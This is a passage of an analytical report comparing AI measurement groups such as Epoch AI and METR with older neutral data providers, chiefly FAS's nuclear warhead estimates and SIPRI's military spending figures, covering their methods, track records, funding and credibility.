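# Neutral data providers before AI: nuclear arsenals, climate and global statistics as precedents for measuring AI

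## What AI trend and testing organizations do, and what a neutral data provider is

A neutral data provider is an organization whose figures both sides of a policy dispute are willing to use. Diplomats who disagree about disarmament cite the same counts of nuclear warheads, and governments that disagree over who should cut emissions start from the same projections of warming. Neutrality in this sense depends on whether both sides will use the figures, not on whether the organization's staff have strong opinions.

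Governments making AI policy have begun to turn to two nonprofits for numbers of this kind. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting facts about machine-learning models. They founded the organization in 2022, after the success of their paper on trends in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. The British government's technology department has worked with Epoch repeatedly, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

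Two other organizations measure AI for a wide audience. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the yearly *AI Index* to "track, collate, distill, and visualize" data on the field. Artificial Analysis, a company, scores models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and sells market intelligence and custom benchmarking to businesses.

### Why policymakers want numbers from outside

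A few companies hold most of what a legislator would want to know about the strongest AI systems, including how much compute a model took to train, what its unreleased successor can do, and how fast the work is going. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave this as the reason for the organization's data work. He wrote that, by default, a few people close to the technology would hold most of the information, and policymakers, journalists and outside researchers would have a limited and delayed view. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar point in November 2026. He wrote that outsiders and policymakers have difficulty judging the rate of progress because most research happens within the leading labs (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

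Companies could narrow the gap by publishing more, and a few do. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score the large developers each year, out of 100 points, on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of that fall probably comes from changes to the index, since the researchers revised their indicators for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists training compute among four topics on which the entire industry is opaque, and reports that many of these areas have stayed opaque for three years. Scores also vary widely between companies (IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney 14), which the researchers take as a sign that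 disclosure depends mainly on what each company chooses.

Even what a company publishes may need outside checking. METR spent about eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and compared it with the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its own agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and argued that labs should have to report such indicators publicly. An outsider would need OpenAI's records to confirm those percentages.

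Demand for figures on AI is unlikely to shrink. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will probably put AI regulation near the top of their agenda, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). To show how much of the investment boom is in the United States, the article uses an Epoch estimate that the country holds more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

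### Four jobs under one name

Sevilla compared Epoch with the AI Index, Artificial Analysis and Our World in Data, a website that curates and charts statistics on long-run world trends, but wrote that "none of them is quite the right analogue". To his knowledge, nobody else worked in Epoch's niche. One likely reason is that "data provider" covers four jobs, and Epoch does three of them, estimating, compiling and testing. It helps to distinguish the jobs because each can go wrong in its own way.

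An estimator works out a quantity that someone knows but has not disclosed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit, publishes widely used counts of nuclear warheads. Most nuclear states keep their totals secret, so FAS analysts make open-source estimates from public documents, satellite images and officials' statements. Epoch does the same kind of work when it estimates the training compute of a model whose developer has not disclosed it, and Sevilla describes this side of Epoch as an "open-source intelligence program". If the government or company later releases the true figure, anyone can see how far off the estimate was.

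A compiler gathers figures that others have produced, reconciles their definitions and publishes them. Our World in Data does this for global statistics and the AI Index does it for AI. Compilers inherit their sources' errors and can add their own by joining series that do not match. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes figures on arms transfers and military spending, is partly a compiler and partly an estimator, because some governments publish usable budgets and others do not. The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm, was also close to being a compiler, although its staff collected the raw answers themselves, largely from local lawyers and other professionals. The Bank discontinued the report in 2021 after irregularities in its data came to light.

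The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does a third kind of job, synthesizing research. Its authors read the published literature, including projections from many independently built climate models, and write down what the literature as a whole supports and with how much confidence. The IPCC does not run climate models itself. The danger in this job is misjudging which studies deserve weight or how to word a finding on which scientists still disagree.

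METR and Artificial Analysis test AI models directly, as does Epoch when it runs benchmarks. None of the four precedents (FAS, SIPRI, the IPCC and Our World in Data) tests what it reports on, and neither did Doing Business. FAS can count a government's warheads from satellite images without that government's permission, but a tester needs permission to examine an unreleased model from the company that owns it. Test results also go out of date quickly because developers replace their models within months.

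A test also may not measure what people take it to measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart of time horizons badly overstates how long a task AI can manage in real work. He explains that a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, and such tasks are tidier than most of what people do at work. He credits METR with understanding the gap and working on it. Naam's analysis also depends on what companies release, and he says little about Anthropic because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

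### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An accurate figure can still have no effect on decisions. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when the information is credible, salient and legitimate all at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a working paper by most of the same team, defines these terms more fully. Credibility is whether a person perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salience is its relevance to a choice the person faces, which depends on timing and scale as well as subject. For example, a forecast of the season's total rainfall is not much help to a farmer who needs to know when the rain will come. Legitimacy is whether the person sees the process behind the information as unbiased and fair, with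 due regard for the interests and circumstances of the people it concerns.

Different audiences judge all three differently. Cash and colleagues give the example of the aquifer under the American Great Plains. State officials would believe an assessment by the state geological survey, on the grounds that the survey employs the best geologists in the state and submits its work to peer review. Local landowners might dismiss the same assessment because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

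The team's main claim is that information falling below a threshold on any one of the three qualities is likely to fail, however well it does on the others. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the intended readers of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, largely ignored it because it pursued questions that interested them little. The early IPCC took great care over peer review, but participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Raising one quality can also lower another. If researchers ask officials which questions to study, the answers will be more useful to the officials, but critics may say that politics has tainted the science. Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for the right balance. They also built the framework largely on studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research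 and fisheries, where secrecy is a smaller obstacle than with warheads or unreleased AI models, so it may give less guidance on figures based on data that outsiders cannot see.

METR's work at Anthropic produced one such number. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The estimate was highly salient because it came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and less than two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Its credibility is harder to establish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October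 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot retrace the estimate and have to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. That is a serious reason to withhold the evidence, but it gives skeptical readers no further reason to trust the estimate.

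### Five questions to put to a provider

Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot evaluate technical information themselves judge it by proxy. They consider whether interests seem to have determined the results, who took part, and whether the organization has been right before. Over time, they can also check whether the scientists were right. Five questions make these proxies specific enough to apply to both warhead counts and benchmark scores.

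1. Who pays for the provider, and who appoints the people in charge? A funder with a stake in the result may bend it, or may only appear to, and the appearance is enough to lose users. Epoch conceded in 2025 that confidence in OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark which OpenAI had commissioned, had suffered because no other AI company had access to the problems.

2. Where do the raw facts come from? A party that supplies the facts about itself can leave out the inconvenient ones, and the provider may never know. Several independent sources make that much harder.

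3. Can outsiders rebuild the number? If the sources and the method are public, a hostile reader can go looking for the mistake, and the provider's good character matters a good deal less.

4. Did anyone later check the number against the truth? A record of estimates that turned out close is better evidence than any statement of method. It is also rare, because it requires the truth to come out. A government may declassify its stockpile one year, but there may never be an agreed true value for what an AI model was capable of.

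5. Does the provider also argue for policies? Opponents of the policy then have a motive to distrust the figure, sound or not. Epoch makes no official recommendations. Sevilla's example is a law that applies to developers above some threshold of training compute: Epoch might estimate how many developers it would catch, and point out that a narrower scope needs a higher threshold, without endorsing either. METR's position is less detached, since it measures AI systems so that the world can avoid "catastrophic mistakes". A reader who thinks the danger exaggerated could accept every one of its measurements and still object to its choice of what to measure.

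## The Federation of American Scientists and the count of nuclear warheads

The FAS warhead counts began at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In the early 1980s, researchers there saw that the public had no reference work with basic facts about American nuclear weapons, such as how many there were and where the military kept them. Thomas Cochran, William Arkin, Robert Norris and their colleagues wrote one, the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*. Its first three volumes covered the United States, the fourth covered the Soviet Union, and the fifth, published in 1994, covered Britain, France and China.

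Because books of that kind date quickly, Norris and Arkin began a column in the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1987 to keep the figures current. The column, the *Nuclear Notebook*, has appeared there ever since. Hans Kristensen joined in 2001, Arkin left in 2002, and in 2010 the project moved from the NRDC to FAS, which was founded in 1945 by scientists who had developed the first American atomic bomb. In *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest*, Norris and Kristensen (2015) attribute much of the column's accuracy to this small, stable team, since an analyst needs years to develop sources and learn where to look. Kristensen still directs the project, with Matt Korda, Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle as co-authors.

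### How the authors build an estimate

The main figure for each country is its stockpile, the warheads in military custody that are available for use. Some are on missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest are in storage. The total inventory also includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the US stockpile in February 2026 at about 3,700 warheads and the total inventory at about 5,042.

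Most of the raw material for the American count comes from the government's own documents. Budget documents often show how many of a weapon the government plans to build, where it will build them and when they will enter service. Agencies also publish maintenance plans and environmental impact statements, and Congress questions officials about the programs. When an agency withholds a record, the authors request it under the Freedom of Information Act. By 2015 they and the NRDC team had filed thousands of such requests. One series of requests led to the release of a Pentagon history of where the United States had stationed nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1977. Censors had removed parts of it, but enough remained for Norris, Arkin and William Burr to work out which types of weapon had been in which countries. Japan, which has a law against nuclear weapons on its territory, learned from the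 column that the United States had kept a large and varied arsenal on Okinawa.

Researchers use such details to build a total, starting with the launchers. For the submarine force, Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, started with 14 vessels, two of which were normally in overhaul. The other 12 had 24 missiles each, or 288 in all. They estimated that a missile carried four warheads on average, which gives 1,152. Similar calculations gave 500 warheads on land-based missiles, 316 for bombers and 500 shorter-range weapons, for a total of 2,468 in operation. They estimated that roughly another 2,600 were in reserve. Anyone can check the number of submarines, but the total also depends heavily on the average load per missile and the size of the reserve, which are much harder to check because photographs don't show them.

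Treaty data used to help the Federation estimate how many warheads each Russian missile carried. New START, signed by Washington and Moscow in 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and required the two governments to exchange figures. Strategic warheads are meant for targets such as cities, bases and factories, while nonstrategic or tactical ones are for the battlefield, although governments have no agreed definition of the second group. The Federation could divide Russia's reported total among the missiles it knew to be in service. The last Russian figures, for September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers.

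Under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead, although bombers normally carry none and their bases may store many. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, instead count the weapons at bomber bases that crews could load quickly, about 200 in Russia's case. Adding about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines gives 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. About 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,794 nonstrategic ones bring the stockpile to 4,400.

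Commercial satellite images help analysts identify launchers and their operating sites. In 2020, researchers for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, tracked Russia's deployment of land-based missiles by looking for upgraded bases with new security perimeters. But states can use camouflage, and images give little evidence of whether a launcher that can fire both conventional and nuclear warheads has a nuclear role. Nearly all of Russia's shorter-range launchers can fire both, so an analyst who assigned a nuclear warhead to each would probably overcount. Kristensen and colleagues say they do not have high confidence in their figure of 1,794.

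Public statements by officials, and occasional leaks, are another source. In year-end interviews with state media, Russian commanders sometimes disclose how many new missiles or submarines entered service. Kristensen and Korda warn in an account of their sources for SIPRI that statements about a rival's arsenal often have a political purpose, such as persuading lawmakers to raise an agency's budget. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, for instance, the Pentagon said Russia had "up to 2000" nonstrategic warheads, and officials repeated the figure for years. In 2021 the Pentagon's intelligence agency gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000, which suggests a number nearer 1,500.

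Press reports need the same care, since journalists copy one another. In 2020, several Indian outlets reported that a new missile, the Shaurya, was nuclear-capable, apparently because it is a land-based version of a nuclear-capable submarine missile. No government, including India's, had publicly confirmed this. Think tanks then repeat such claims, so an analyst who finds the same claim in five places may have only one source.

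The authors compare each data point with several sources and, where they can, with private conversations with officials. Other experts review the draft, and the *Bulletin*'s editors may then take it through several rounds of editing. Outsiders can check most of the published sources but not the conversations, so they can reproduce only part of the count. The authors are most confident in their estimates for the United States, Britain and France, less confident for Russia, and least confident for China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

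### Why plutonium gives too high a count

A quicker way to estimate a secret arsenal is to divide the amount of fissile material a country has made by the amount in one warhead. Every warhead needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and outsiders can estimate how much a country's reactors and enrichment plants have made. If a hypothetical country had made 600 kilograms of plutonium and each warhead took 6 kilograms, the estimate would be 100 warheads.

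Kristensen and Korda call it a common oversimplification to estimate a country's arsenal by dividing the fissile material it has produced by the amount needed per warhead. The production figure may be wrong, because it depends on assumptions about how efficiently the plants ran. The amount per warhead varies with the design. Most important, nuclear states generally keep some of their material in reserve. The division therefore gives an upper limit on what a country could have built, and Kristensen and Korda use it only for that purpose. To estimate the actual number, they look at how many aircraft and missiles the country has to deliver warheads, what its strategy seems to require, and what intelligence agencies have said or leaked.

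Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a web page since updated for 2026, estimate that Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. They put the number of warheads at about 90, based on the number of Israeli delivery systems and estimates by American intelligence. Claims of 200 to 400 are common in public debate, but the top of that range is twice what their plutonium estimate would allow. Similarly, they think North Korea has material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60.

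The argument against simple division is sound, but it does not prove that 90 is right. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so nobody outside its government can compare the estimate with an official figure. The estimate also relies heavily on leaked American assessments, and outsiders cannot inspect how the agencies reached them.

### The estimates against the official figures

The American stockpile is different because the government has released its true size several times. The first modern release came on May 3, 2010, when the Obama administration declassified the total for every year up to September 2009. Until then the government had published totals only for the years to 1961. Officials had described some later cuts as proportions, but outsiders did not know the totals to which these applied. In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in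 charge of the warheads, announced that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in 2007 the White House promised a further 15% reduction.

The following table compares four FAS or NRDC estimates with the official totals. The percentages give the size of each error relative to the official total.

| Estimate | Official figure | Miss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 (February 2009) | 5,113 (for September 2009, released May 2010) | 87 too high | 1.7% |
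| 5,100 (draft, spring 2010) | 5,113 (for September 2009, released May 2010) | 13 too low | 0.3% |
| 4,650 (early 2013, unchanged in 2014) | 4,804 (for September 2013, released 2014) | 154 too low | 3.2% |
| about 3,708 (2024) | 3,748 (for September 2023, released 2024) | 40 too low | 1.1% |

The estimate that missed by 13 warheads deserves the least weight, though Norris and Kristensen are proudest of it. They had just finished the draft when the Pentagon released its number, and the printed article already gives 5,113, so outsiders have only their word that they had estimated 5,100. The two figures are also for different dates. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, guessed that the stockpile had already fallen to just above 5,000 by the day of the release. The estimate of February 2009 is a better test. Its error of 1.7% is impressive because the team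 made it more than a year before the disclosure, with no recent official total to start from.

Later estimates were easier to make, because the Federation of American Scientists could start from the last official number and subtract retirements. In 2014 its estimate was better than the old figure of 5,113, which would have been 309 warheads too high, twice the Federation's error. In 2024, however, repeating the government's figure of 3,750 for September 2020 would have missed by two warheads, while the Federation's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* described its own estimate as "only 40 warheads off". The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence of skill at estimating, although it does show that the Federation's estimates had not drifted far from the official count.

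The Federation's largest miss on the American stockpile came to light in 2014. Early in 2013 Donald Cook, who ran defense programs at NNSA, told a conference that the stockpile was 87% below its 1967 peak of 31,255, which would have meant 4,063 warheads. Kristensen recounts in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* that this did not fit his team's estimate of 4,650, so he wrote to Cook, who corrected the figure to "approximately 85%", or about 4,688 warheads. The team kept its estimate. When the government released the total in 2014, it was 4,804, and Kristensen explained in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the estimate had rested in part on Cook's email.

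Cook's correction was essentially right, since the actual reduction was 84.6%, which rounds to 85. But half a percentage point of 31,255 is 156 warheads, almost the size of the error, so a rounded percentage could not have established the total to within a hundred. The remark was consistent with any total from about 4,530 to 4,840, but the team seems to have taken it as confirmation of a number it already had.

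FAS also pressed the government to release figures that would reveal errors in FAS's estimates, which few estimators do. The Defense and Energy Departments must declassify the size of the stockpile jointly, and they do not do so automatically. They released the 2015 total, 4,571, because FAS had petitioned for it, as an Energy Department official confirmed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*. In 2023 the government refused two such requests, according to a 2024 letter from FAS to the administration. Gizmodo quotes the Energy Department's view that releasing the numbers was not "in the best interest of the United States". The government released the 3,748 figure after another request in 2024.

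### The Soviet arsenal and the Chinese tunnels

All four rows of that table concern the most open of the nuclear states. The one large disclosure about a secretive state revealed a much larger error in the estimates. In September 1993 the New York Times reported that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. That was 12,000 more than generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, which relayed the report, so the accepted figure of about 33,000 had been 27% too low. Viktor Mikhailov, head of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, also said that Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium was more than twice as large as commonly believed.

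The American government, despite its spies and satellites, had probably made the mistake. The article does not say who was wrong, but its headline refers to what the "U.S." thought. President George H. W. Bush had also announced in 1992 that the United States would buy 500 metric tons of Russia's bomb-grade uranium, apparently believing that this was most of Russia's stock, which was actually more than 1,200 tons.

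The NRDC team probably made a similar error. Norris and Kristensen wrote in 2015 that they rely more on Western intelligence agencies for information about Russia and other secretive states than for information about the United States, and it would be surprising if their predecessors had avoided an error that those agencies made. In the same month as the disclosure, Cochran and Norris (1993) wrote in *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, a paper they had revised many times since 1990, that the Soviet bomb program "remains largely shrouded in secrecy". It would still be wrong to record the 12,000 in FAS's record as the team's own published error, since the newspaper was describing a general belief.

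The episode shows that accurate estimates of the American arsenal don't guarantee accurate estimates of others. An analyst who comes within 2% for a country that publishes its budgets may be off by a quarter for a country that publishes nothing, and readers will not find out until something like the collapse of the Soviet Union weakens the state's control over the information. Even the 45,000 figure comes from a newspaper report, and no outsider has audited it. FAS now estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, when the Soviet arsenal was about twice the size of the American one. That is consistent with a Soviet figure of around 45,000, so FAS appears to have accepted the correction.

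In the case of China, the high estimates were the doubtful ones. In 2011, news reports about underground military facilities led to widely repeated claims that China might have as many as 1,800 to 3,000 warheads. Versions of the high estimate appeared in a Georgetown University project, the Wall Street Journal and a Russian defense weekly. The *Notebook* kept its estimate at roughly 250. The existence of tunnels does not show how many warheads are in them. In 2012 General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, told journalists that the Chinese arsenal was "in the range of several hundred".

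Kehler's answer carries weight because a larger Chinese arsenal would have strengthened the case for his command's budget. But it is a less independent check than it seems, because outside counts of China's warheads rely partly on American intelligence estimates. If the agencies had missed a large hidden stockpile, FAS might well have missed it too.

The same caution served them less well when China began to expand its arsenal. In their account for SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda wrote that it remained to be seen whether China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, as the United States had repeatedly predicted, because many earlier American projections had proved exaggerated. The FAS estimate for 2026 is 620 warheads, about two and a half times the figure of a decade or so earlier. In 2022 the Pentagon predicted that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. FAS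 analysts now say that part of that growth is well under way, but that the rest depends on how many silos China builds and how many warheads it puts on each missile.

### Users on both sides of the argument

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, relies on FAS even where the military has a figure. Its April 2026 briefing, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, reports a statement by Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, that Russia had "up to 2,000" nonstrategic warheads, alongside FAS's estimate of 1,477. The analysts cite FAS alone for the number of deployed American warheads. SIPRI also uses the count, and its yearbook's nuclear tables summarize the work of the FAS authors.

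The FAS and military figures in the congressional briefing were more or less separate measurements until the following month, when Kristensen and colleagues used the military's count to revise their own. Correll's command had stated in March that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were strategic. The American government had not disclosed its count of the Russian arsenal in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues found that their strategic figure already matched, but their total was too low. They reasoned that "up to 2,000" nonstrategic warheads was a ceiling, so the true total had to be somewhat under 4,600, and raised their nonstrategic estimate from 1,477 to about 1,794, an increase of 21%.

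This was a reasonable response to new evidence, and they explained it in print. It also means that the Russian count now depends partly on the American military's estimates. In the same article, they warn about reports that keep citing one another, sometimes without the reader's knowledge, and point out that the US military, the source of most public information on Russian numbers, tends to prefer worst-case estimates. Agreement between FAS and Strategic Command on Russian nonstrategic weapons is therefore weak evidence that the count is right.

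FAS is open about its view of the weapons it counts. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) says its work includes advocating "responsible reductions" of nuclear arsenals. When he announced the 2014 figure, Kristensen wrote that American and Russian arsenals were vastly larger than national security required, and that he hoped President Obama would be bolder in his remaining years. Kristensen and colleagues write that the nuclear states' plans to keep large arsenals conflict with the spirit of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they contribute to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The funding comes from private donors, several of which have a history of supporting arms-control work. Over the years they have included the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ploughshares Fund, the New-Land Foundation and, for the 2024 American issue, Longview Philanthropy.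 The published lists of funders include no governments or weapons manufacturers.

This has not ruined the count's standing, since people who want a bigger arsenal still use it. *America's Strategic Deterrent* (Peters, 2026) is the nuclear forces chapter of a yearly assessment of American military strength by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It argues that even the current modernization program is not enough, and its chart comparing the arsenals of Russia, the United States, China and North Korea draws on three issues of the *Notebook*, along with a Pentagon report and a RAND Corporation study. Norris and Kristensen also claim that analysts in India and Pakistan use the column as the benchmark for what the other side has. That is their own account, whereas Heritage's use of the *Notebook* can be checked in its footnotes.

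A count can be widely used and still be biased, because people will use a biased figure when they have no other. Someone who wanted to reduce American forces would have a motive to make rival arsenals look small. The estimates of the American stockpile show no sign of a political lean, since one was too high and three were too low. There is some evidence of a tendency toward low figures for rivals, in the Russian nonstrategic count before this year's revision and in the doubts about China's growth. But the significant increase in Russia's nonstrategic weapons that Strategic Command predicted in 2020 has not appeared so far, and the State Department reported in 2026 that it had no indications of a large-scale one. I would say only that the Federation's errors on rivals look smaller than those of the people who have accused it of complacency, and that neither side has an official Russian or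 Chinese total to settle the question.

The Federation has also published figures that reflect badly on politicians whose stated aims it shares, which suggests that its count is more than campaign material. Obama had spoken of a world without nuclear weapons. When his administration declassified the 2013 total, Kristensen pointed out that the administration had cut only 309 warheads in four years and that the large reductions of the previous three decades had all come under Republican presidents.

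### Fewer official figures

Governments now release less of the information these estimates depend on. Only the United States, Britain and France, of the nine nuclear states, have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. The first Trump administration stopped publishing the American total in 2019. The Biden administration released it in 2021, declined to update it for the next few years and published it again in 2024. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer give figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads or deployed missiles, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads. France announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing its numbers too.

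The loss of New START matters more for the Russian count. Before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications under the treaty. These gave each government direct information about the other's forces, and outside analysts could check that their own breakdowns added up to the published totals. Russia has provided no data since September 2022. The United States published its last totals in May 2023, 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

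Russia could, in theory, increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by loading stored warheads onto missiles and bombers it already has. Loading bombers would take hours or days, submarines months and land-based missiles possibly years. Much of this would be hard to see from a satellite because the launchers would look the same. The State Department judged that Russia had probably gone over the limit toward the end of 2025, though not by much. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in open-source estimates of Russian forces to fall until a new agreement provides for data exchange. They have also lost access to several Russian websites that the state cut off after it invaded Ukraine.

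The American count will remain reliable for longer, since Congress still demands budgets and agencies still publish plans. But the latest official total is for September 2023, and FAS reached its 2026 estimate of 3,700 by subtracting the warheads it believes the military has retired since then.

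## SIPRI and its figures on arms and military spending

Many readers first see the Federation's warhead counts in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI also publishes two long-running data series of its own, on military spending and on international transfers of major weapons. Unlike the Federation, it was set up by a government, which still provides much of its funding.

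In 1964 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed a peace research institute to commemorate the country's 150 years of peace. A royal commission led by Alva Myrdal, a diplomat and politician, planned the institute. According to SIPRI, the commission's 1966 report recommended concentrating on armaments and arms control, with research "directed towards practical-political questions". The Swedish parliament established the institute as an independent foundation on July 1, 1966.

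### Who appoints the board and who pays

Under SIPRI's *Statutes*, the Swedish government appoints the chair and the seven to nine other members of the governing board after the board, the research staff and the staff unions nominate candidates. Terms last up to five years, and the government can renew them once. The board appoints the director after consulting the researchers and the unions. The present chair, Stefan Löfven, is a former Swedish prime minister, but none of the other seven members is Swedish, and the director, Karim Haggag, is Egyptian.

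The board approves the general direction of research but does not decide which findings to publish. SIPRI's *Rules of Procedure* (2024) leave that decision to the director, the director of communications and the managing editor, who consult the head of the relevant research area. The staff elect an observer who can speak at board meetings and propose items for discussion but cannot vote. To get a spending estimate changed, a minister would therefore have to go through a mostly foreign board and then a director whom the government did not appoint.

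The protection is limited, since the government adopted the statutes and they do not forbid it to instruct the researchers. The government also names the two auditors, one of whom is currently a Foreign Ministry official, but they examine the accounts and the administration, not the research.

The Swedish government has more leverage over SIPRI through funding than through appointments. According to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026), the Swedish parliament's core grant in 2025 was 28.4 million kronor, or 25% of SIPRI's operating income of 112.6 million. The grant was 47% of income in 2018, and its amount has not changed since, so inflation has reduced its value while other income has grown. SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024* shows a further 19 million kronor from Swedish government agencies, which brings the Swedish share for that year to 45%. Other governments gave 22.4 million kronor, about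 a fifth of the total, and the rest came mainly from foundations, the European Union and the United Nations.

One of the Swedish contributions, a "strategic grant" from the Foreign Ministry, fell from 32.5 million kronor in 2022 to 15 million in 2024. The ministry did not settle the 2023 amount until July 31 of that year, which, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2023*, left the institute struggling to find other money, especially for salaries. SIPRI ran deficits in 2023 and 2024, and its reserves fell from 16.8 million kronor to 6.1 million. The institute attributes the cuts to pressure on public budgets, and nothing in its accounts links them to its publications. The cuts do show that the statutes, which protect researchers from orders, give the institute much less protection against losing funding.

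### How SIPRI measures military spending

SIPRI's spending database covers the years from 1949 to 2025. It counts both running costs and investment for a state's armed forces, including peacekeepers, and its defense ministry. *Trends in world military expenditure series*, an entry in Altiorem's online research library, lists the components as personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement, research and development, and military aid, which counts toward the donor's spending. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes the total as an input measure, which shows the resources the military absorbs rather than how well it can fight.

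Most of SIPRI's work is compiling data from other sources. Each year it sends a questionnaire to finance and defense ministries, central banks and statistical offices. It also uses budgets, defense white papers and governments' answers to similar questionnaires from the United Nations, and supplements these with statistics from NATO and the International Monetary Fund. For the 16 countries that belonged to NATO before 1999, SIPRI traditionally took its figures from the alliance. SIPRI also tries to improve the data governments report. In April 2024, it joined the UN's disarmament office in training officials to complete the UN's spending report.

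When a source stops publishing or changes its definition, SIPRI applies the yearly change in another source to the existing series. For example, a country's usual source might give 100 for one year and nothing for the next, while a source with a narrower definition goes from 80 to 88. SIPRI would then extend the first series by the same 10%, to 110, and print the figure in square brackets to mark it as an estimate. This preserves the trend even if neither source's level is quite right.

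SIPRI explained in 2007 that it generally assumed national data to be accurate until it had evidence to the contrary. An understated budget can therefore enter the database unless somebody finds the missing items. SIPRI also warned that the data were better suited to comparisons over time than to accurate comparisons between countries, yet most news coverage compares countries. When SIPRI put world spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, TASS's *Global military expenditure gains 2.9% in 2025 to $2.887 trillion* reported that the United States, China and Russia together accounted for 51% of it. That share depends heavily on the estimate for China, whose official budget leaves out a good deal of military spending.

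### China's budget and SIPRI's estimate

China publishes an annual defense budget, but some of its military spending appears under other headings. The People's Armed Police, for example, has both military and internal security duties, and the government publishes its budget separately. SIPRI adds such items to the official figure. For some of them, including its 2021 figures for the People's Armed Police and for science and technology, SIPRI links to the Chinese budget documents so readers can check them. SIPRI's figure for additional military research and development is much harder to check because SIPRI has had to estimate it.

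Until 2021 SIPRI estimated China's military spending with a method based on a 1999 analysis. Tian and Su revised the method in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021), using English and Chinese sources. The table shows the estimates for 2012 and 2019, with the 2012 budget converted at the exchange rate SIPRI used for its own estimate.

| Year and method | Official budget | SIPRI's estimate | Estimate above budget |
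|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, old method | $106 billion | $166 billion | 57% |
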